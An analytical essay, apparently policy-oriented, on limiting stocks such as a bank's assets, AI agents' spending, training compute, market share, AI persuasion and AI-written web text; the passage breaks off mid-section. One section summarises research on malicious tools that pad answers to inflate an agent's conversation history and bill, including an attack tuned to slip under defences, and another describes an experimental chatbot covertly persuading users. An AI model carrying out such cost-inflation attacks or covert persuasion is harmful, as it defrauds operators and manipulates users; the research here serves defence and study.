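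A cap on the resources an AI agent can hold needs a rule for the surplus. If the cap is $2,000 and an agent at the cap earns 5% a month, it has to hand over $100 a month or stop investing. Unless someone decides in advance where that money goes, the agent will probably spend it on something that doesn't count toward the cap.

### The asset cap on Wells Fargo

The US Federal Reserve capped the size of Wells Fargo, a large and growing bank, for more than seven years. The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018), issued in February of that year after a scandal over fake accounts, faulted the bank for pursuing growth without adequate control of its risks. The order required better controls and barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets.

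The cap applied to average assets over the current and previous quarters. If the bank averaged $1.90 trillion in one quarter, it could average $2.00 trillion in the next, so a brief surge in deposits didn't break the rule. The cap had no end date and would stay until the bank had put acceptable plans into practice and an independent review had satisfied the regulator.

The Federal Reserve (2020) stressed that the cap didn't forbid any type of activity. During the pandemic, the Federal Reserve exempted loans to small businesses under two emergency programmes, but required the bank to give its gains from them to the Treasury or to approved non-profits. That condition is worth copying, because any exemption from a stock limit creates a reason to grow in the exempt category, and removing the profit removes much of that reason.

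The cap did stop the growth. From the end of 2017 to early 2025, the assets of other large US banks grew by between 18.5% and 141.8% while those of Wells Fargo barely changed, according to *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*. National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo* compares deposits. Wells Fargo held about $1.34 trillion in both early 2019 and early 2025, while deposits rose by 56% at JPMorgan Chase and by 43% at Bank of America.

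One analyst estimated that Wells Fargo had missed out on about $540 billion of deposits because of the cap. Such estimates depend on how the bank would have acted without the cap, which nobody can observe. Another analyst thought that weak demand for loans had held back new business in 2025 more than the cap had. Still, the gap between Wells Fargo and every large rival is hard to explain without the cap.

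Much of the business presumably went to other banks. A cap on one bank does not limit the whole sector, just as a cap on one company's agents does not stop other companies from running more.

The bank also changed what it held. *Wells Fargo cuts deposits to meet Fed order* reports that it shed $15 billion of deposits from financial institutions in the first quarter of 2018. By the end of that year its assets had fallen by $56 billion, but they were riskier on average. *Constrained by Fed cap, RWA density rises at Wells Fargo* puts risk-weighted assets, which count risky loans more heavily than safe ones, at 65.8% of total assets, up from 64.6%. The increase was small, and the risk-weighted total still fell slightly, but an increase is to be expected because a bank with capped assets has a reason to hold whichever ones earn most. An agent limited to 500 accounts would likewise do best to keep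 the 500 most powerful ones, so more powerful accounts should count for more toward the limit.

According to American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?*, the bank's chief executive had hoped to meet the conditions for lifting the cap by the end of September 2018. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted it on 3 June 2025. If the cap had expired on the date he hoped for, the bank would have been released years before its controls were ready. The regulator kept the rest of the order in place until March 2026.

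Wells Fargo's finance chief said that growth would be gradual, but the bank's assets rose by $82 billion, or about 4%, in the third quarter of 2025 and passed $2 trillion for the first time, as *Wells Fargo assets surpass $2trn as cap lift fuels expansion* reports. This may be harmless for a bank with working controls. But where sudden growth would do damage, whoever lifts a stock limit should temporarily replace it with a rate limit or raise the cap in steps.

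A company could use the same design for agents that run a business, freezing their combined holdings until an outside reviewer is satisfied with the controls. The hard part would be counting those holdings. The Federal Reserve could use figures that every large bank already had to report each quarter, but no such accounts exist for agents' holdings.

### Limits on what agents spend

Agent software limits what agents spend more often than what they hold. The limit may apply to each model call, each session or a period such as a day. These invented figures are for an agent that runs 100 sessions a day with 20 calls in each.

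| Limit | Most it can spend in a day | Most it can spend in a year |
|---|---|---|
| $0.05 per call | $100 | $36,500 |
| $0.50 per session | $50 | $18,250 |
| $20 per day | $20 | $7,300 |
| $1,000 in total | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Only the last limit caps the total, so a project that can afford to lose no more than $1,000 needs it, perhaps with a daily limit as well. The daily limit caps only the amount per day, and the first two limits don't cap even that, because the agent can make more calls or start more sessions.

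*Budget*, Docker's documentation for its agent software, describes a limit on each session. The operator can cap money, text processed or working time, and a session that passes a cap stops permanently. Helpers that an agent starts draw on the same budget, which avoids the problem of the fifty purchasing agents. But each new session gets a fresh budget, and no budget applies unless the operator sets one.

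The software checks the budget only between turns, so a run can exceed it by the cost of the current turn. Docker therefore advises leaving some headroom. The software counts no spending for models without a listed price, but it warns the operator when this happens.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran their budgets or spent without one. The cases involve 21 software projects, and each is based on a public report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. In some cases, a program that kept retrying a failed step spent thousands of dollars before anyone noticed.

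The catalogue can't show how common overruns are. Khan searched for overruns, so it leaves out agents that stayed within budget, and it also leaves out closed commercial platforms, whose faults are not public. The 63 cases do show that the problem recurs across independently built projects. Two people who classified the reports separately mostly agreed on which were confirmed overruns but only moderately on their causes, so the counts by cause are less reliable.

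In 11 of the cases, several agents shared a budget and raced each other for it. Suppose $10 is left and two agents check the balance at the same moment. Each sees enough for an $8 job and starts one, and together they spend $16. When Khan reproduced the race, the agents overspent in all 30 runs. They never overspent when a counter let only one agent at a time check and reserve money. Khan also wrote a tool that rejects programs containing this mistake before they run. For a single agent, a four-line counter worked just as well.

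Khan's default method for reserving money before each call set aside four to six times what calls actually cost, because nobody knows beforehand how long a model's answer will be. A more exact estimate was nearly right but added one or two seconds to each call. Costs are even harder to estimate for models that reason at length before answering, because providers charge for hidden text that the usual cap on answer length doesn't cover.

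### Attacks that run up the bill

An outsider can also make an agent overspend. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies malicious tools that agents consult during a task. Such a tool returns a plausible answer padded with extra text and suggests another check. The agent's software keeps the answer in the conversation history, which the model processes again at every later call, and the provider charges for it each time.

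The history is a stock, and the cost of each call depends on its size. If the first prompt has length P and each answer adds T, the text processed over N calls is

total = N × P + T × N(N − 1) ÷ 2

With P and T both at 1,000 units of text, ten calls process 55,000 units and a hundred calls process about five million. Ten times as many calls cost about 92 times as much, although every answer is the same length. Limiting the length of each answer can't prevent this, because the extra cost comes from processing the text that has accumulated.

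In the worst of 243 runs, the model processed 14,293 times as much text over the session as in its first call. An attacked session cost at most $3.40, compared with $0.025 for a harmless one. These sums are small, but they would matter to a company that runs thousands of sessions a day.

Zhang and colleagues propose four limits, which software checks before an answer enters the history. They cover the size of the prompt, the growth of the history, the number of further calls an answer can trigger, and total spending. Two of the attacks the researchers built show why both growth and total spending need limits. One starts with small answers and then suddenly lengthens them, which a growth limit can catch before the budget is gone. The other keeps growth just below what the defences seem to tolerate, so only the limit on total spending stops it.

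The four limits contained all 41 recurring attacks when the researchers replayed them under three settings, though an attacker in a replay can't adapt to a new defence. Of 3,830 public collections of code for connecting agents to tools, only 71 had any visible safeguard of these kinds, and none had all four.

The spending cap also stopped legitimate work. An agent completed 13 of 24 tasks with a fixed cap of $0.10, and 22 when it could keep spending as long as it was making progress. The test of progress is probably the weak point, because an attacker who can fake progress can extend the budget.

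Another option is to reduce the existing stock, for example by shortening or deleting old answers in a session's history. After shortening, 10 or 11 of 12 tasks that relied on the history still succeeded, depending on the provider, compared with only two after deletion. Keeping everything in full raised the average cost of a session by 21% to 36%.

### Rules that count computation

Governments have started to count the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations on a computer. The count is a cumulative total, which suits training because a model retains what it has learned after training ends.

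| Rule | Total computation | Operations per second | What happens above the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | Extra duties |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | None | Extra duties |
| Aguirre's reporting rule (proposed) | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ | A duty to report |
| Aguirre's caps (proposed) | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ | A ban |

Neither of the two laws in the table is a cap. The EU's AI Act lets a company train as large a model as it likes, provided it meets its duties. If the model passes 10²⁵ operations, the company must carry out extra safety assessments and reduce the risks they reveal. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict access to models and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The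 EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

SB 53, in force since January 2026, works similarly. Developers above its threshold must report critical safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework.

Aguirre's Keep the Future Human proposes a "hard cap" on computation and a "rate limit" on how fast an AI system runs, which are nearly the terms used in this report. Their purpose is to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The hard cap fits training, because its effects stay in the model, and the rate limit fits speed, which lasts only while the chips are running. By Aguirre's rough conversion, the speed limit corresponds to about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips working together, so it also caps how much hardware one system can use at a time, though not how many separate systems may run.

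The rate limit and the limit on total computation also work together. At 10²⁰ operations a second, a system takes about 116 days to perform 10²⁷ operations. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* count all the computation that led to an output, back to the last point where a person significantly changed the input, so an agent that keeps building on its own work uses up the total as it runs. If training its model took half the total, it could run at full speed for about 58 days before a person had to step in. This is an inference from the definitions, but it would mean that a runaway agent's count resets only when a person significantly changes its input.

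### Who counts, and for how long

The count should follow a model when it changes hands. In Aguirre's scheme, adjusting a model adds to its total, and the total for a small model trained on a larger one's output includes the larger one's total. The EU's guidelines are looser. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original's training computation. If four companies in turn each add 30% of the original amount, the model's total training computation more than doubles, but on a simple reading none of the four has exceeded the threshold.

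A fixed limit also becomes outdated as technology improves. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the EU's threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would soon pass it. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. When passing a threshold triggers duties, developers then face more paperwork for models that may no longer be exceptional.

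A fixed cap on computation would still limit the total used, but it would limit AI capability less as algorithms became more efficient. Aguirre cites a finding that image recognition needed 2.5 times less computation each year for the same performance. If that held for the most capable systems, after five years developers could achieve with 10²⁵ operations what had once taken 10²⁷. Aguirre accepts this and would let an international agency lower the cap.

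### Developers' rules for their models

AI developers also publish rules for their models' behaviour, which restrict resources by purpose. In the September 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI told models not to pursue computing power, data, credentials or other resources as goals of their own. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude models, Anthropic asks them not to gain or keep power in unauthorised ways, and neither document sets a numerical limit.

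No single numerical limit would suit every task, since an agent that manages a data centre needs far more resources than one that books flights. But a rule that an agent may acquire only what its task requires is hard to check from outside, because an agent with 400 accounts may need all of them or only ten. Whoever deploys the agent knows the task and is best placed to add a numerical limit, for example by allowing 20 accounts and requiring approval for any more.

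## Limits on market share

A firm's market share also builds up, but it is an unusual stock because it is the firm's sales divided by the whole market's sales, so it can fall while the firm grows. In the year to June 2021, Bank of America's deposits rose by 8.4%, according to S&P Global, but its share of US deposits fell by 0.22 percentage points because the national total rose by 10.6%.

A share can also rise when the firm does nothing. Suppose a market has 100 customers and 30 of them buy from one firm. If a rival with 25 customers closes and those customers stop buying altogether, the firm's share rises from 30% to 40%. It would then breach a 35% cap without having gained any customers.

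Averaging the total over a longer period softens such jumps. *Study & Recommendations Regarding Concentration Limits on Large Financial Companies* (2011), by the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators, recommended measuring one limit against a two-year average of the industry's liabilities. Suppose a bank owes $94 billion and the industry's total falls from $1,000 billion to $900 billion in a crisis. The bank's share is 10.4% of the latest total, which would break a 10% limit, but 9.9% of the two-year average.

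Market shares add up to 100%, so a cap on each firm's share can work only if there are enough firms. A 30% cap requires at least four firms. If only three companies could make an AI model good enough for some task, at least one would have a third of the market or more, and enforcing the cap would leave some customers without a supplier.

A cap on the number of units owned avoids these problems. The US once limited each owner to 20 AM and 20 FM radio stations nationwide, and a rival's closure could not put anyone over that limit. But if the market shrinks, the same 20 stations become a larger share of it.

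### What keeps a share in place

Switching costs are the money, time and risk involved in changing supplier. They make customers reconsider less often, so a firm's existing market share drains away more slowly. Suppose a firm serves 60% of customers, but its product has fallen behind and it now wins only 20% of customers choosing a supplier. The table shows how its share depends on the fraction of customers who choose again each year.

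| Customers who choose again each year | Share now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 60% | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| A tenth | 60% | 56% | 52% | 44% |

The difference between the firm's share and 20% shrinks by a constant fraction, like a stock that fades steadily.

Network effects and accumulated data affect the inflow instead, by helping a firm with a large share win new customers. A network effect makes a product more useful as more people use it, and data from past customers can help a firm improve its product. If 60% of people choosing a product pick the firm's because 60% of people already use it, the firm's share won't fall, even if a rival has built something better.

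The same reasoning should apply to AI models. A company that sends a model simple requests can probably switch to another in a day, while one that has spent months testing a model and connecting it to company records cannot. So it matters whether a figure for an AI developer's market share counts all customers or only new ones. Fast changes in share among new customers are weak evidence that a dominant position would disappear quickly, because new customers have nothing to switch from.

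### How merger review combines a level and an increase

US antitrust agencies measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares. It is close to zero in a market of many small firms and reaches 10,000 when one firm has everything. For firms with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, it is

1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

If the last two firms merge, the shares become 40%, 30% and 30%, and the index rises to 3,400. The increase is always twice the product of the merging firms' shares, here 2 × 20 × 10 = 400.

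Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, the agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it meets either of two tests.

| Test | Threshold | The example |
|---|---|---|
| Index after the merger | Above 1,800, with a rise of more than 100 | 3,400, with a rise of 400, so the merger meets the test |
| Merged firm's share | Above 30%, with a rise of more than 100 in the index | Exactly 30%, so it narrowly misses |

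The firms can try to rebut the presumption, and they need stronger evidence the further a merger exceeds the thresholds.

These figures date from 2023. The 2010 guidelines set the thresholds at 2,500 and 200, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) explains, so a merger that raised the index by 150 points, to 2,200, would have escaped the presumption then but not now. Both agencies kept the stricter version in February 2025, though many people had expected the Trump administration to drop it, according to WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025). It was still in force in June 2026. *The Merger Guidelines Memoranda* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, calls keeping it a blunder and the worry about rising concentration misplaced, which is mainly an objection to where the agencies draw the line.

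The rule resembles a stock limit combined with a rate limit, except that it limits the increase per merger rather than per year. Suppose a firm with 40% of a market buys ten small rivals one after another, each with 1%. The first purchase raises the index by 80 and the tenth by 98, so every increase stays below 100, but the firm ends up with 50% of the market. The agencies can prevent this by examining a series of purchases together, which their guidelines allow.

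Antitrust agencies have no merger to examine when a firm grows by winning customers. If one of five equal firms gains one percentage point of market share a quarter, drawn evenly from the other four, its share rises from 20% to 40% in five years. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration rises from 2,000 to 2,500 without triggering a merger review. If two of the five had merged instead, they would have reached 40% immediately and the agencies would have presumed harm. Antitrust law can still punish a dominant firm for unfairly shutting out rivals, but it doesn't forbid a large share in itself.

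### Television audiences and bank deposits

Until 11 January 2027, a US rule bars any company from owning commercial television stations that together reach more than 39% of the country's households with televisions. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, voted 2–1 in August 2026 to repeal the rule, as Law360's *FCC Lifts 39% Broadcast Ownership Cap In Controversial Vote* reports. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2026), the FCC will instead judge case by case whether deals that would have broken the rule serve the public.

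Critics quoted in Roll Call's *FCC opens door to larger local broadcast ownership groups* (2026) say the FCC has no authority to lift the cap. The FCC replies that in 2004 Congress only told it to "modify its rules", which leaves it free to modify them again. Manfredi (2026), in *FCC Killed the Broadcast TV Ownership Cap*, expected the dispute to go to court.

The 39% rule caps the level of a company's reach, but it limits popularity less than one might expect. Reach counts the households that a company's stations can serve, whether or not anybody watches, so a hit programme doesn't raise it. A company gets close to the cap mainly by buying stations. The case-by-case replacement is more flexible but doesn't guarantee a ceiling, because several deals might each seem acceptable even if their total would not.

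The limit on bank deposits restricts how a bank can increase its share. Under the U.S. Code, regulators may not approve a merger between banks from different states if the resulting bank would hold more than 10% of all US deposits. A bank can still exceed 10% by attracting depositors, as Fortune (2023) points out. In 2011, the Financial Stability Oversight Council thought this exception would matter little, because large banks had gained share mostly through acquisitions. If that continued, it expected the limit to keep banks from growing far above 10%.

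That forecast has held up fairly well. JPMorgan Chase passed 10% through its own growth and held 11.2% of US deposits in early 2023, according to *JP Morgan heading for highest ever share of US deposits*. But a bank's share can also grow quickly without acquisitions. JPMorgan's rose by 0.73 percentage points in the year to June 2021, when government relief payments were filling bank accounts.

The bank limit has an exemption for failing banks. JPMorgan used it to buy First Republic in May 2023, although it was already over 10%, as *Lawmakers ask how big is too big for US banks* (2023) explains. The exemption makes sense because few other banks may be able to rescue a large one quickly. But it lifts the limit during crises, when large banks already tend to gain share. The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Study of the Effects of Size and Complexity of Financial Institutions* (2025)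 describes research on 17 advanced economies since the 1870s, in which a country's five largest banks typically gained share during a crisis while small banks failed or sold themselves.

Banks also found ways around the definition. Bank of America went above 10% by buying institutions that the limit did not yet cover. A bank near the limit can also replace deposits with less stable kinds of borrowing, which lowers its share of deposits without making it smaller. Congress responded in 2010 with a second limit, which bars acquisitions that would leave a company with more than 10% of the financial industry's total liabilities. That limit doesn't restrict internal growth either. The cap on Wells Fargo did restrict internal growth, but it froze one bank's assets at a dollar amount, regardless of its market share.

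### Whether to cap the level

The main objection to capping a firm's share is that it punishes success. A firm usually gains customers by offering something better or cheaper, and a cap makes the firm turn some of them away.

A cap also weakens competition before any firm has to turn customers away. Suppose a market has 1,000 customers and no firm may serve more than 400. A firm that already has 400 gains nothing by cutting its price, since it can't accept the extra customers. It would earn more by raising the price until only 400 people want to buy. Its rivals then have less reason to keep their own prices low. The Financial Stability Oversight Council accepted in 2011 that firms near a limit might compete less vigorously, even though its limit covered only acquisitions. It expected enough unconstrained competitors to remain, which is less likely in a market with three or four firms.

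A third drawback is lost efficiency, if large firms can produce more cheaply. One study in the council's 2025 review found that all US banks except the seven largest still became more efficient as they grew. A cap that affected only those seven would therefore reduce efficiency little, while a much lower cap could reduce it substantially. Another study, of postwar Germany, found that larger banks gained little efficiency and lent to riskier borrowers.

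A dominant position may be hard to reverse. A regulator can relax a cap, but a rival that has closed will seldom reopen with its old staff and customers. A firm also does not always keep its position on merit. In the research on banking crises, the largest banks had taken more risk beforehand and suffered greater losses on their shares, and they appeared to survive partly because governments rescued them.

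The strength of this reply depends on how long a firm keeps its market share. If half of customers choose again each year, a cap mostly prevents a problem that would soon have gone away. A cap on the level is easier to justify if only a tenth choose again each year, and easier still if network effects help the firm win new customers despite a worse product. But even a brief excess matters where a large share does immediate harm.

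Regulators can discourage a firm from growing, without capping its size, by making growth more expensive. For example, they require the world's most important banks to fund themselves with extra capital, which is money from owners that absorbs losses, and the requirement rises with a score that reflects a bank's size and connections to other firms. In 2023 the Federal Reserve proposed narrower steps between the requirements, so that a small increase in the score would have a smaller effect. It also proposed averaging some figures over days or months, because a bank can temporarily shrink just before a single measurement date.

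### Many firms relying on one AI model

Merger review already covers AI companies, as it does other firms. A market share limit meant to stop too many firms from relying on one AI model would go further. What follows is an inference from the rules for banks and broadcasters.

One fault or outage could affect all of those firms at once. This danger is the same whether the model's developer gained its customers through mergers or by making the best product, so a limit on acquisitions would address only part of the problem. A rate limit of two percentage points a quarter would only delay the danger, since a model's share could still grow from 20% to 60% in five years. The delay would, however, give its users time to prepare alternatives.

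Market share should be counted by model, because several products can run on the same one. Suppose five AI assistants have 25%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 15% of a market, which gives a concentration index of 2,050. If the assistants with 25% and 15% run on the same model as one of those with 20%, that model has 60% of the market. If the other two assistants run on separate models, the index for models is 4,400. A licence to use a model usually isn't a merger, so dependence on one model could grow without anyone reviewing it.

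Reliance on a shared supplier might also weaken competition among its customers. The council's 2025 review describes a study in which firms charged higher markups when lending in their industry was more concentrated. The study's explanation is that competing firms were borrowing from the same banks. Rival shops that take pricing advice from one AI model might also compete less, though the model may lack the reasons a bank has to discourage price wars among its borrowers.

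Regulators may do better to limit dependence on a model than its market share. Suppose a health regulator decides that no more than 80 of a country's 200 hospitals should have to stop work if one model fails. If 120 hospitals use the model but 50 of them have tested a way to work without it, only 70 depend on it, which is within the limit. The developer still has a reason to compete, because it can keep gaining customers as long as enough of them have a fallback. The regulator would have to check each fallback, since a second assistant that runs on the same model would fail at the same time.

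## Limits on influence over what people believe

AI systems can change what people believe through several stocks. They can shift an individual's opinions, strengthen the habit of relying on AI, and make a population's views and writing styles more alike. They also add to the published text from which people and later models learn.

| Stock | How AI changes it | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Moves it towards a position | Points on a scale of agreement |
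| Reliance on AI | Strengthens the habit | Share of tasks a person hands over |
| Variety in a population | Makes texts and views more alike | Similarity of two texts picked at random |
| Published text | Adds AI-written pages | Share of all pages |

### How long a changed opinion lasts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. The study compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, in text conversations about UK policies. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. AI moved opinions about 14 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and elite debaters moved them about eight points more.

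In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 gave new ratings, typically ten months after the conversation. In this group, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to a charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and canvassers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

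In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) contacted people a month after they had discussed a political issue with GPT-4o. Smithsonian magazine reports that US voters in one study talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The resulting shift was two or three points out of 100, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*.

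Two experiments found that the effects of talking to an AI did not fade. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) measured how willing 400 people were to accept that they might be wrong. Talking to an AI increased that willingness, and the increase was the same two weeks later. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had an AI argue against conspiracy theories that participants believed, which reduced their belief by about 20%.

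The second result is now less certain. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published data contained stray rows and that the screening rules did not match the analysis. The researchers report that their corrected results are similar in direction and size, and the journal is checking them.

| What AI changed | Measured again after | Share of the effect left |
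|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | All |
| Views on UK political issues (2025) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Support for a candidate | 1 month | About a third |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Views on UK policies (2026) | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

Changes in political opinion do not seem to fade by a constant fraction each month. A constant rate that left 14% of the change after ten months would leave about 82% after one month, but the one-month studies found only about 40%. Most of the change probably disappears within weeks while a small part lasts much longer, although the experiments used different models, issues and people.

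Persuasion without AI can fade too. In *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change*, most effects of scientific information on people's beliefs were undetectable after six months.

### What repeated exposure adds up to

Suppose each week's exposure to AI moves a person's opinion by one point. The table shows the total shift, measured just after the latest exposure, under three assumptions about how these shifts fade.

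| Time | Half fades every four weeks | 14% never fades, and the rest fades as before | Nothing fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 3.1 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 8 weeks | 4.7 | 5.2 | 8 |
| 26 weeks | 6.2 | 9.0 | 26 |
| 52 weeks | 6.3 | 12.7 | 52 |

With steady fading, the shift levels off near 6.3 points. The middle column is closest to the follow-ups on political opinions, assuming that any effect that lasts ten months is permanent. In that column, the fading part of the shift has almost stopped growing after half a year, but the lasting part still adds about seven points a year.

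Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested slow persuasion. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

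Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. If that effect fades as the effect of AI persuasion did in the ten-month follow-up, about three of the 21 points will last.

The covert chatbot therefore added far less than a point a week. The shift was measured only once, at the end, so the result fits two possibilities equally well. The chatbot may have added 0.21 points a week, with each addition fading by half every four weeks, in which case the shift would never exceed 1.3 points. Or it may have added 0.125 points a week that never faded, which would come to 6.5 points after a year.

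The experiment also can't easily distinguish a one-point effect from no effect. If the three groups were equal in size, chance could produce differences of up to about 0.09 standard deviations in a simple comparison, though adjusting for people's earlier views would reduce this. The experiment is much better evidence against a large covert effect than against a small one.

The chatbot also had to wait for the topic to arise, so part of the explanation may be that people seldom discuss economic policy with one. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

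The simple model assumes that every week adds the same amount. Later weeks could add less, because somebody who already agrees has little room to move. They could also add more if exposure changes what people see next. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly gave US users of the social network X either an algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. (Nature Asia puts the number of participants at 4,965.)

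Switching the algorithm on made people's opinions more conservative, but switching it off did not reverse the change. One reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterward. The list of accounts a person follows is a separate stock that can keep influencing opinions after the original exposure ends, and a limit on hours of exposure would not cover it.

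Few experiments last long enough to detect influence that accumulates slowly. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reviewed a decade of persuasion experiments in one leading journal and found a median exposure of 101 seconds. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) recorded four weekly AI conversations with each of 770 Italians. But participants judged for themselves how much their opinions had changed, and those who stayed may not be typical, since 2,644 people had registered.

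A better test could give people one, two or four persuasive AI conversations and measure their opinions a year later, which would show whether the lasting effects of each conversation add up. The test could adapt an experiment in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, which repeated a protective message after ten days and measured its effect after 30 days.

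### Reliance, skill and variety

People seem to grow attached to AI with use. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in every group found a chatbot more competent and useful with each session, felt closer to it, and told it more about themselves. This suggests that reliance builds up, but it doesn't show how fast reliance would fade if people stopped using the chatbot.

There is some evidence that skill declines. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors' detection rate in examinations without AI was 28.4% before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so some other change at the clinics may explain the drop, and it does not show whether the doctors regained their skill with practice.

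Which limit fits depends on how quickly doctors recover the skill. If a few weeks of practice restore it, a clinic could allow heavy use of AI with regular breaks. If recovery takes years, the clinic would need to cap the share of examinations that use AI. Regular days without AI would help in either case, because they give doctors practice and let the clinic measure how much skill remains.

Variety can fall even when each person benefits. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), about 300 people wrote short stories, some using plot ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative on average, so no single writer had a reason to give up the AI's help, but those stories were also more similar to one another.

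How long this loss of variety lasts depends on why people write alike. If it is because they use the same tool, variety should return when they stop, but if they have absorbed the tool's style from years of reading, it will return slowly or not at all. An experiment with one writing session can't show which is true.

### AI-written text on the web

About 24% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The study covered 5.1 million pages from publicly available copies of the web going back to 2019. The share of pages with such text rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

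AI-written text is less common on the most prominent sites. It appeared on 11.6% of pages on the sites that other important sites link to most, and on 27.5% of pages on the least connected ones, such as small-business sites. If people mostly read prominent sites, less than 24% of what they read is AI-written. Visokay and colleagues also cite an audit of 186,000 US newspaper articles from summer 2025, which found detectable AI text in about 9% of them.

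These estimates rely on software that guesses whether a person or a language model wrote a text. The researchers correct for its errors by testing it on labelled examples and on pages published before language models were common. Some error probably remains, since the corrected estimates for 2019 still reach 4.9% in one group of sites.

The company Graphite found that AI's share of new English-language articles (a rate) was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026, while Visokay and colleagues found that its share of all pages (a stock) was rising faster than before. Both can be true because the total takes time to catch up with what people are adding.

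If half of all new pages were AI-written and new pages replaced a fifth of the web each year, AI's share of the web would rise from 24% to 29% after one year and 41% after five, and would approach 50%. The figures for new pages and replacement are invented, but AI's share of the web moves toward its share of new pages, just as a firm's market share moves toward its share of new customers.

### Training models on model output

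Later AI models learn from AI-generated text. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models get worse, which researchers call model collapse. Rare kinds of text disappear first, and each generation then learns from a narrower range.

Whether model collapse happens depends on what developers do with the human-written text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) analysed a series of simple linear models, each trained on data generated by earlier ones. The table gives the approximate error as a multiple of the first model's.

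| Models trained so far | Each round's data replaces the last | The same, but with a larger AI-written set each time | New data is added to everything before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

When new data replaces old data, each model's errors pass to the next in full. If developers keep all the old data instead, each new round makes up a smaller share of the total and adds less error. The total error is then the first model's error multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds 1.65. Using more AI-written data each round slows the growth of error but doesn't stop it.

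*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable under pure replacement in another simple model. It also reports that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. Both results come from models far simpler than a chatbot.

Researchers disagree about how much human text is enough. *Position* (2025), a paper on the meaning of model collapse, points out that the human share still falls towards zero when developers keep all the text from earlier rounds. If every round contributes the same amount of text, the human share is 10% after ten rounds. Some researchers hold that models suffer unless the AI-written share shrinks almost to nothing. Part of the dispute is about definitions. If "collapse" means that error grows without limit, a model whose error stays 60% higher has not collapsed, but it is still worse.

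For training, the most useful limit is probably a minimum amount of human text, much like the minimum population of fish. This minimum is easy to maintain because stored text doesn't degrade. But the text does become dated, so developers would also need a supply of new human writing, which is harder to protect.

### Three possible limits

None of these experiments tested a stock limit on influence, so the limits below are inferences from them. The first is a cap on how much persuasion each person is exposed to, which could apply within one conversation or across many.

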